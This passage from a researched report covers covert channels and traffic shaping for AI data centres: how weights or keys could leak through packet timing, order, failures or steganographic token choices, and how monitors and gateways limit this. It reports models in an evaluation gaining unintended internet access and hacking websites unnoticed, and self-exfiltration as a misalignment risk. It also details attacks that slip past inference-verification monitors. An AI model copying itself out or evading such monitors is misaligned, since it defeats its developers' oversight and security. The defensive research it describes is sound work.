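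A gateway could close the channel completely by never sending acknowledgements, but the outside machine would not know whether its data had arrived. Randomising the timing of acknowledgements does not change their contents, so the gateway must also write the contents itself or clean them as NetWarden does.

### Prevention and detection

A detector avoids the overhead of dummy packets, but it has to distinguish a hidden message from ordinary variation. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe suggested recording every change in traffic of at least 24% from one minute to the next. About 95% of normal changes were smaller than this, so the rule would flag about 45 harmless changes in a 15-hour day. By their figure, a program could leak 0.15 bits per second while staying below the threshold. A lower threshold would reduce the leak but produce more false alarms.

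False alarms are a bigger problem on large networks. Xing and colleagues cite a median of 500 new connections per second for popular services at Facebook. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 432,000 false alarms a day. NetWarden is therefore designed to apply countermeasures with almost no loss of performance, so that false alarms do little harm.

Many detectors look for unnatural patterns in the gaps between packets. In Prendergast's test, normal gaps formed a single cluster, while the malicious app produced two distinct peaks. Other detectors measure how regular the gaps are. Prendergast warns that a covert channel can make traffic either more or less regular, depending on the service, so a detector has to compare the traffic with that service's normal behaviour. A program that imitates the normal behaviour may escape detection.

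*Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* found that traffic with hidden messages has much the same statistical properties as some normal traffic. A search for outliers may therefore miss it. Classifiers trained on labelled examples can separate the two, but they give less assurance against methods that were not among the examples. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* points out that senders can also use channels that adjust automatically to get past new filters.

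Xing, Morrison and Chen argue that a perfect detector is nearly impossible without complete knowledge of what happened on every machine. For example, a partial acknowledgement may be a hidden message or may just mean that some data got lost. They add that an operator with such complete knowledge should arguably have no security holes in the first place.

A fixed schedule avoids this problem because it shapes every program's traffic as if the program were malicious. But it can destroy a hidden message without anyone learning that a program tried to send one. To catch such attempts, the operator can place a detector on the protected side of the shaper, where the original timing is still visible. If the detector misses a message, the shaper still keeps it from the accomplice on the link, and a false alarm need not interrupt anyone's work.

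A constant rate makes it much simpler to monitor traffic outside the shaper. A second device on the link can check that every packet has the right size and leaves at the right time, within the known error of the clock. The device needs no model of normal behaviour, because any larger deviation means the shaper is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

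## What would shaping add to an outbound limit on AI training machines?

An outbound limit, which the previous section called a volume limit, caps how much data can leave the machines. It suits AI companies particularly well because a model's weights, the secret they most want to protect, fill terabytes. Constant-rate shaping adds almost nothing to the protection of the weights, but it helps protect small secrets on the same machines, such as encryption keys, which can leak under any practical limit.

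### What a training cluster holds and sends

A training cluster is a group of machines, often with thousands of AI chips, that train a model together. The weights are the numbers the model learns, one for each parameter. At one byte each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1 terabyte (TB). The cluster also saves checkpoints so that training can resume after a crash. A checkpoint contains the weights and other numbers that the training method tracks for each weight. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for bandwidth limits in AI data centres, puts the full training state at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the same model might take up about 10 TB. The training code is much smaller, and an encryption key is typically only 256 bits.

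Very little of this has to leave. Engineers need progress logs, error messages and test results. Whether larger transfers are needed, such as checkpoints for a backup site, depends on how the company organises its work.

An intruder may break in over the network, an employee may abuse legitimate access, or a supplier's software may contain hidden code. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over years, with up to $1 billion. They also consider the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might try to copy itself to an outside machine. They treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to it.

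Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included such self-exfiltration among eight misalignment risks in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts that the company can reliably stop future attempts. He points out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its advanced AI agents. An outbound limit is a useful addition to monitoring because it slows even a theft that nobody notices.

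### From Anthropic's controls to the SL5 draft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to limit uploads from language-model servers to the minimum that customers need. An attacker who controls every server still has to get the weights past the limit. The device that enforces the limit only has to count bytes, so it can be much simpler than the servers and easier to secure.

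Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, in May 2025. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is stealing weights, its security systems can block the transfer. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being caught, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the controls more modestly, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, and gives no figure for the limit. Its overall security programme aims to stop most attackers without state backing, but does not cover nation-states or insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

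In 2025, Anthropic also called the limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, in case these become necessary. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped its key workflows under extreme security practices and explored which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation.

The SL5 draft, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, goes further. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a 2024 RAND report's term for security that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft requires the whole SL5 network to be air-gapped from external networks. Within it, the machines with direct access to the weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", and hardware has to limit how fast data can leave each enclave. Anthropic's controls rely partly on detection, whereas the SL5 limit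 has to prevent theft of the weights even if every attempt goes undetected.

An outbound limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. They also suggest ways to reduce the outflow, such as having the enclave summarise results before sending them or remove the "thinking" text that a model writes before its answer.

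Thiergart and colleagues leave the actual limit open, to depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. The calculation itself is simple. If M is the size of the weights in bits and T is the shortest acceptable time for stealing them, the limit can be at most

R = M/T

For 1 TB and five years, this gives 51 kilobits per second (kb/s).

That may be plenty for a training cluster's logs, but not for a service with many customers. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 chips, serving a model of six trillion parameters at full load, sends out 1 to 2 megabytes (MB) of text per second. A thief who could use all that capacity would need 35 to 69 days to extract the model's 6 TB of weights from one rack, but less than a day from a hundred racks. The thief would have to disguise the data as answers, which would slow the theft. Even so, a limit loose enough for a large service protects the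 weights far less than one set for training logs.

### How long a theft takes

The next table shows how long a thief who can use the whole limit would take to send various secrets at different rates. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 100 MB of code | 1 TB of weights | 10 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Mb/s | 5 microseconds | 16 seconds | 1.85 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 0.26 ms | 13 minutes | 93 days | 2.5 years |
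| 10 kb/s | 26 ms | 22 hours | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1 bit/s | About 4 minutes | 25 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

At 50 Mb/s, a company has less than two days to notice and stop the theft. At 1 Mb/s, it has three months, which may be enough against a criminal gang but not against a state that can stay hidden for years. At 10 kb/s, the weights would be worthless long before the thief had them all. Brown and colleagues show that compressing the weights before sending them shortens these times.

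No practical outbound limit protects a key. Even at 1 bit per second, which is far too slow for most logs, a program could leak a key in about four minutes. Any rate high enough to be useful also puts the code at risk.

### What changes when the rate is constant

A constant-rate shaper is also an outbound limit, because data can't leave faster than its schedule allows. But an ordinary limit sets only a maximum, so traffic can vary freely below it.

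Suppose a gateway enforces a limit of 10 kb/s by forwarding at most ten 125-byte packets a second, each as soon as it arrives. A malicious program can't exceed the limit, but it can still leak data by choosing when to send each packet. If an accomplice on the link can time packets to the millisecond, the program can pick any 10 of the 1,000 milliseconds in each second, which gives about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, or 78 bits. At 78 bits per second, 1 TB of model weights would take more than 3,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over three seconds.

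One leaked key can be as damaging as the theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require any transfer above the enclave's limit to travel on an encrypted physical medium such as a hard drive. If someone secretly copied the drive on the way, a leaked key would let them decrypt everything on it. A limit based on the size of the model does not stop the key from leaking. Constant-rate shaping would stop a program from leaking it through packet timing. Keeping keys where programs cannot read them protects against more kinds of leak, and the SL5 draft requires AI chips in the enclaves to store their keys in hardware that the host computer cannot access.

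How much shaping helps also depends on where an accomplice could watch the traffic. Inside an air-gapped building, the accomplice would first need access to the cables. The SL5 draft allows encrypted links between buildings that may be far apart, and an outsider could tap one of these links. The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, in case one device has a flaw, but Thiergart and colleagues still list the security of long-distance links against nation-states as an open question. These links are the most natural place for a constant rate.

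A constant rate, though, guarantees a steady flow to an approved recipient. A malicious program can fill every slot with stolen data without changing how the traffic looks outside the gateway. Anthropic's controls check for unusual bandwidth use, and a monitor of that kind would miss the theft if it were outside the gateway, so it belongs on the protected side.

### Who fills the spare capacity

Training machines produce data unevenly. Suppose a cluster's logs average less than 10 kb/s, but after a crash the engineers need a 50 MB error report. Sending the report takes 11 hours at 10 kb/s and less than seven minutes at 1 Mb/s. The operator might therefore want the faster link, even though at least 99% of its capacity would usually be unused.

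If the training machines can use the spare capacity at any time, a thief can use it too, and can steal 1 TB of weights in 93 days instead of 25 years. If the link instead speeds up on demand, a malicious program can send a message by changing the rate.

The gateway can avoid both problems by sending packets at 1 Mb/s all the time and limiting how many of them carry real data:

1. It keeps an allowance for real data, which grows by 10,000 bits every second until it reaches one day's worth, or 108 MB.
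2. Each packet of real data uses up part of the allowance.
3. If no real data is waiting or the allowance has run out, the gateway sends a dummy packet.

If B is the largest allowance the gateway can save up and r is the rate at which it grows, the real data that leaves in t seconds is at most

B + r × t

The error report fits within a full allowance, so it can leave at the link's full speed. A thief gains almost nothing from that speed, because a full allowance covers only one day of a 25-year transfer.

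The table compares the three arrangements for 1 TB of weights and a 256-bit key, assuming a trustworthy gateway that keeps perfectly to its schedule.

| Arrangement | Approved recipient gets the weights in | Someone watching the link, without keys, gets a 256-bit key in |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 kb/s, no dummies | 25 years | About 3 seconds |
| Constant 1 Mb/s, sender may fill every slot | 93 days | Never |
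| Constant 1 Mb/s, real data limited to 10 kb/s | 25 years | Never |

The third arrangement is better than either measure alone, but it still can't stop a key from reaching an approved recipient, because the key could fit in a single packet. Preventing that requires the content checks described earlier.

A real rate of 10 kb/s on a 1 Mb/s link has an overhead of 9,900% by the formula given earlier. But the link carries only 10.8 gigabytes a day in total, which is negligible for a data centre.

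### Logs, checkpoints and training across sites

Shaping works best when little data has to leave and a short delay does no harm. A cluster that records 1,000 eight-byte measurements every ten seconds produces 6.4 kb/s of data. A constant 10 kb/s stream can carry each batch in about six seconds. Someone watching the link can't tell whether training is running, has crashed or has finished.

Checkpoints are far larger. If the cluster saves 10 TB every six hours and sends it all to a backup site, a constant-rate link has to run at 3.7 gigabits per second (Gb/s). To deliver each checkpoint within ten minutes, it has to run at 133 Gb/s and send dummies for all but 40 minutes of the day. The dummies may cost little on the company's own fibre, but even at 3.7 Gb/s, 1 TB of weights can leave in 36 minutes, so the link is useless as an outbound limit. It is safer to keep checkpoints inside the protected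 area or move them on encrypted drives.

Training one model at several sites creates the same problem in a form that is harder to avoid. The sites have to exchange gradients, which are the corrections that training calculates for the weights. A full set contains one number per weight, so at one byte each it takes up as much space as the weights themselves. **A limit that lets one full set of gradients out each day also lets out one copy of the weights.**

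Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, sending 1 TB each time requires 800 Gb/s. Lucid Computing notes that some newer methods let each site work alone for 100 to 500 steps between exchanges. This reduces the rate to between 1.6 and 8 Gb/s, but even 1.6 Gb/s is enough to send the weights in 83 minutes. Compressing the gradients would reduce the rate further. Constant-rate shaping could hide when the exchanges happen, but it could not make the link slow enough to protect the weights.

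Thiergart and colleagues therefore require each Weight Enclave to stay within one facility and prohibit direct network connections between enclaves. They acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculatively suggest carrying gradients between sites once a day on physical media. A daily 1 TB shipment would move as much data as a network link running at about 93 Mb/s all day. The data would still leave, but people could check and approve each shipment.

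### Bandwidth limits against undeclared training

A bandwidth limit can also restrict what a data centre does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries could check that a known data centre is not secretly training a large model. One proposal is to divide the chips into groups with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, could send out enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to exchange gradients with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but they would not need to see the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

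Lucid Computing has worked out such a design in more detail. The design divides a data centre into "pods" of 72 chips. Each pod is just large enough to run a current leading model, which Lucid assumes has six trillion parameters. A pod may send and receive at most 1 Gb/s, averaged over 60 seconds, which Lucid estimates is at least twice what it needs to serve users. A router sends each request to a random pod so that pods cannot easily pass data to one another.

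Lucid's estimate of the effect on training a model ten times as large goes as follows:

1. The larger model has 60 trillion parameters. At 8 bytes each, its training state takes up 480 TB. One pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the operator has to divide the model among 16 pods.
2. Each token of training text has to pass through all 16 parts and back again. That takes 30 transfers between pods of about 33 kilobytes each, or nearly 1 MB per token.
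3. At 1 Gb/s, a pod can receive enough data for about 127 tokens per second. Without the limit, it could process 12,000, so training is 94 times slower.
4. The router picks pods at random, and only one in 16 holds the part of the model that needs the data. Each transfer takes 16 attempts on average, which makes training about 1,500 times slower.

If the operator can compress the transfers to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 370 times, close to Lucid's main claim of at least 350. But if the operator can choose which pods share a router, it can put all the pods with the same part of the model behind one router. The random choice then does no harm, and with compression, training is only about 25 times slower. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

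These figures are rough engineering estimates that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude. When Lucid published them, it had not built the design or let anyone try to defeat it. Better training methods could reduce the slowdown, and the design does not aim to stop the training of models small enough to fit in one pod. Lucid has a commercial interest in the idea because its engineers are building the proof of concept. Thiergart and colleagues also thank Lucid's chief executive, Kristian Rönn, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, although they note that this does not imply endorsement.

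Lucid's "traffic shaping" limits how much data a pod can send but doesn't hold the rate constant. A pod can send anything from nothing to 7.5 gigabytes in any minute, in any pattern. At the maximum rate, a six-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could leave a single pod in just over 13 hours, so the limit is far too high to prevent theft. Filling the unused capacity with dummy packets would not slow secret training any further, because the maximum rate would stay the same. But it could stop inspectors who measure the traffic from learning how busy the company's service is.

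## How much could still escape through a shaped gateway around an AI data centre?

A bandwidth limit can slow undeclared training, but inspectors can't use it to find out what a data centre has computed. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that records a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving, so that the operator has to account for it later. The record is useful only if the operator can't hide data in traffic that looks legitimate, so the gateway also has to shape the traffic.

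Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives examples of rules that the United States and China might agree on. Operators might have to report AI systems during training, run only models on an approved list, and keep them away from banned uses such as fraud. A government and its companies might break such rules together, so the suspected leaker is the operator. It owns both the machines inside the gateway and the equipment just outside, so it could send leaked data and also receive it. The outside equipment can read the traffic and tell real packets from dummies.

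### A packet's path through the gateway

Customers' questions normally reach a data centre encrypted. Equipment at the edge decrypts them and passes them to the machines with the AI chips. The Secure Gateway Device, as Cankaya and colleagues call it, sits between the two. An answer on its way out goes through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites header values that the sender may choose freely. A machine that opens a connection, for example, can pick any of about 28,000 port numbers. At 1,000 connections a second, that choice alone could carry 15 kb/s.
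2. It stores the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule, at the link's full speed.
3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge, from the contents of a group of packets. Only the hash goes to the inspectors.
4. The operator keeps the contents. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

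The new header values have to be random, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. But whoever chose the random values could hide a message in them, so the operator and the inspectors generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal them. The gateway compares the numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picks 1011 and the inspectors pick 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one side picks at random, and neither side can control it. The two sides prepare these values in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

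Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, passive parts that divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's devices send. The inspectors can check that the gateway used the agreed values, and the operator can recompute the hashes and check that nothing else reaches the inspectors. The operator also retimes the hashes, because the inspectors' device could otherwise leak the operator's secrets through the timing of the hashes it sends.

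A hash of very little text could reveal the text. If each hash covered one token, the inspectors could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try all plausible sequences of almost seven tokens in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

The inspectors can check a small sample of the records. If the operator misreports one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. The operator has to store far more. For 100,000 chips, the upper estimate is 1.26 million terabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

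### What the schedule leaves open

The table gives upper estimates of how much could escape through four channels that could survive header rewriting. The fixed packet counts and fixed order described below are meant to close the top two.

| Channel | Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each time window, one link | 1.9 kb/s | 130 years |
| Order of packets from 1,000 connections, one link | 620 Mb/s | Under 4 hours |
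| Faked failures, 200,000 chips | About 1 kilobit a day | Over 17 million years |
| Choice of words in answers, 200,000 chips | 40 Mb/s | 2.3 days |

Suppose the gateway collects packets over a 10 ms window and then releases them together. A 100 Gb/s link can carry 125 megabytes in that time, or 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. By choosing how many packets to send, the operator can convey log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, per window, which is about 1,900 bits per second. With 100 ms windows, the rate falls to about 226 bits per second, but packets wait longer.

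These figures are for one link. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token travels in its own 200-byte message. At that rate, 200,000 chips send 640 Gb/s, which takes at least seven links. Together, the seven could leak about 13 kb/s with 10 ms windows.

The order of packets is a much larger channel. The operator controls all the connections and can choose how to interleave their packets, whereas most research on covert channels considers a single connection. Cankaya and colleagues call the capacity potentially very high but give no figure. If 1,000 connections share the link equally, nearly any of them can supply the next packet, so the choice of connection conveys almost ten bits per packet. At 62.5 million packets a second, that is about 620 Mb/s.

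The proposed remedy is to give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and send them in an order the gateway sets. The operator can then signal only by opening and closing connections. If it closes 100 connections a second and can choose among 100 windows for each, it can still send about 660 bits per second. The gateway could cut this to almost nothing by closing connections only at set times, such as once a minute.

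Dummy packets alone can't keep the count fixed, because the operator can recognise them. If each of 1,000 connections has one slot per window, the operator could send up to 100 kb/s by choosing which slots carry real data. To prevent this, the gateway would have to hold back the start of each answer and then release the text at a steady pace. An answer that stalled would count as a failure.

Failures can also carry a message. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have 96 failures a day. If an answer can run to 8,000 tokens, the point at which a failure cuts it off can convey up to 13 bits, for a total of about 1.2 kilobits a day.

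This estimate leaves out the choice of which answer to interrupt. With a million answers under way, that choice would add 20 bits per failure and bring the total to about 3 kilobits a day, which is still tiny but enough for a short message. The inspectors can watch for unusual failure rates, and the gateway could interrupt some answers at random so that false signals obscure the operator's.

### Data hidden in the model's answers

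A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server then picks one partly at random. Where several tokens are plausible, a dishonest server can instead pick the one that encodes the next bits of the hidden data. The answer still reads normally, and shaping does not stop the leak.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) limit this channel by rerunning some of the answers on a trusted server. A computer's random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all the rest. With the same model, question and seed, the trusted server should pick the same tokens. It can check all of an answer's tokens in parallel, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing the answer.

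The two servers can produce different tokens even if neither is compromised. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. A rounding difference can swap the top two totals if they are 7.312 and 7.309, but a swap is suspicious if they are 7.3 and 6.1. In the experiments, the top totals were close enough for rounding to change the choice for only about 2% of tokens.

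An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can use only the tokens that the trusted server would accept. If it would accept A different tokens at some point in the answer, the attacker can convey at most

log₂ A bits

there. If 2% of the positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the limit is 0.02 bits per token. The limit holds for any code the attacker might devise.

In practice, Rinberg and colleagues have to accept more, because about 0.1% of honest tokens look highly unlikely to their scoring method. They therefore sort tokens into three classes:

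- **Safe** tokens are ones that an honest server could plausibly have picked with the same seed.
- **Suspicious** tokens fail that test but are among roughly the eight that the model itself scored highest. Each can convey up to three bits.
- **Dangerous** tokens fail the test and also have a low score from the model.

They ran 500 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations through four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided dangerous tokens could send less than 0.5% of the roughly 17 bits per token that free use of the vocabulary would allow. That puts the limit at about 0.085 bits per token, which Cankaya and colleagues round up to 0.1. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 chips, this gives 40 Mb/s.

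The estimate assumes that every chip is busy and that the operator manipulates every answer. The operator needs no dishonest customers, because it can read all the answers outside the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues say their limit slows an attacker by more than 200 times, but that is relative to an attacker who can send any token. Such answers would be gibberish, and a simple filter would catch them. The improvement is smaller against an attacker who writes plausible text.

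### How many false alarms?

The latest version of the paper gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract gives "< 10⁻²", or less than 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Rinberg and colleagues plot the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign, and Cankaya and colleagues also cite the result as 10⁻⁴.

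The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at a rate of one in 10,000, and more than 99% would at one in 100. Even the lower rate is too high for inspectors to treat each alarm as evidence of cheating.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested having the checker raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 answers, it flagged at least 98% of honest streams. It also completely missed an attack in which the server doesn't know the seed and hides data by choosing among the model's highest-scoring tokens, because those tokens can be suspicious but never dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

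Their own test accumulates evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch where the leading tokens were not nearly tied. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after an answer with such a mismatch and may fall after an answer without one. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the test's most aggressive setting, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and its absence halves the score. For honest traffic, the average factor is

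0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 200 to one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in the measured rate brings the limit to 1%. The full test averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a near-tie.

In every stream, it caught the attack made without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can better avoid detection by swapping tokens only where the top two are nearly tied. Against Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attack sent 0.03 bits per token, and no stream triggered an alarm within 250 answers. On 200,000 chips, that rate would be 12 Mb/s, enough to send 1 TB in about eight days. Inspectors could check far more than 250 answers, but this would help only if the attack caused more of the telltale mismatches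 than ordinary rounding does.

The 1% limit also assumes that the normal rate of mismatches was measured on a server known to be honest, with the same hardware and mix of questions as the one being tested. A company that fears a future break-in can arrange this, but inspectors who distrust the operator from the start may have to measure the rate on their own machines.

The most complete remedy is to remove the rounding differences. If a rerun always gives exactly the same answer, the trusted server can reject every mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in 2026 to make its model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly without slowing them much. The operator would also have to log details such as which questions the chips processed together. It must not be able to choose the seeds, or it could try many and keep one whose correct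 answer happened to contain the bits it wanted to leak. The procedure that generates the random header values could also supply the seeds.

### If the cluster only trains

The estimates above are for a data centre that serves customers. A cluster that only trains models produces no answers, so the 40 Mb/s channel disappears. If its logs leave as one constant-rate stream, the operator can't vary the number or order of packets either, and could then hide data mainly in the content of the logs.

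Rerunning the training can't reproduce readings such as chip temperatures and fan speeds. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the agreement to limit how much of this data may leave, and inspectors can use the hashes to check that the operator complies. In the earlier example, a cluster logs 1,000 measurements every ten seconds. If the last four bits of each are unpredictable, the operator can replace them with its own data and send out 400 bits per second. At that rate, sending 1 TB would take more than 600 years. Rounding off those bits would close the channel.

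Failures would remain, and 96 a day is one every 15 minutes on average. If the log records the time of each to the second, the operator can convey about ten bits per failure by choosing when it happens, which again makes about 1 kilobit a day.

This small budget applies only while the trained model stays inside. If the operator is allowed to send the weights to another site, the weights can carry hidden data. Hiding one bit in each of a trillion weights would be enough to carry 125 gigabytes. To rule this out, the inspectors would have to reproduce the training exactly, which takes far more computing than checking a sample of answers.

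### Ways around the gateway

All these figures assume that data can leave only through the gateway. In May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published Cankaya's survey of other routes, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. It considers radio waves, power cables, hidden optical fibres, and sound travelling through air, metal or cooling water.

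Some of these channels are fast. Researchers have sent 100 kb/s through a concrete wall by using ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter. With special equipment, others have sent 17 Mb/s as ultrasound through a steel block about six centimetres thick. Software alone has sent about 1 kb/s over a power line by varying a processor's electricity use, and a hidden modem could send several megabits per second.

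Closing every such channel completely would be extremely expensive, so MIRI proposes to tolerate a few kilobits per second. The physical limit on any of them is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Sensors force the sender to transmit quietly. To hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1 kb/s, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, though an AI cluster's enclosure needs openings for air, power and cables.

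The equipment would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This doesn't include guards or inspections, and taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

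The plan relies on an operator who wants to appear honest. Unlike a thief, who may need to succeed only once, the operator must avoid being caught even once, because that would expose the breach of the agreement. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks until the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from cheating.

Whether a leak of a few kilobits per second is tolerable depends on what the operator wants to send out. At 5 kb/s, sending the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, even at one byte per parameter. Secret training across several sites would also be impractical. A company guarding encryption keys could not accept such a leak, but here the operator already has its own keys.

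Text is harder to contain. At 5 kb/s, 54 megabytes can leave in a day, enough for roughly nine million English words. An operator could run a banned project inside the data centre and send out only its conclusions. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect. Cankaya and colleagues likewise think the main remaining risk is secret computing whose results fit through a very small channel. They propose checking separately what the chips are doing, for example by comparing the declared work with the cluster's capacity and tapping the links between its machines.

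The gateway also leaves incoming messages largely unrestricted. Customers' questions can contain anything, so the operator can hide instructions for secret work in them. Rewording every incoming question might destroy such instructions, but it could also make the answers worse.

### From design to hardware

Nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation processed about 39 Mb/s, less than a two-thousandth of what a single 100 Gb/s link carries. They argue that the parts already exist. NetWarden rewrote headers at 100 Gb/s, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of specialised network taps to record trades with precise times. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with one AI server behind it and another to check its work.

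No such device seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the later working paper, Cankaya still invites experts to find flaws in the wider system on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Tests would also have to show how often equipment produces a hash that doesn't match when nobody is cheating. A mismatch can come from cheating, a software error or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If accidental mismatches are common, an operator can pass off cheating as a malfunction, and inspectors who treat every malfunction as cheating could wreck the agreement.
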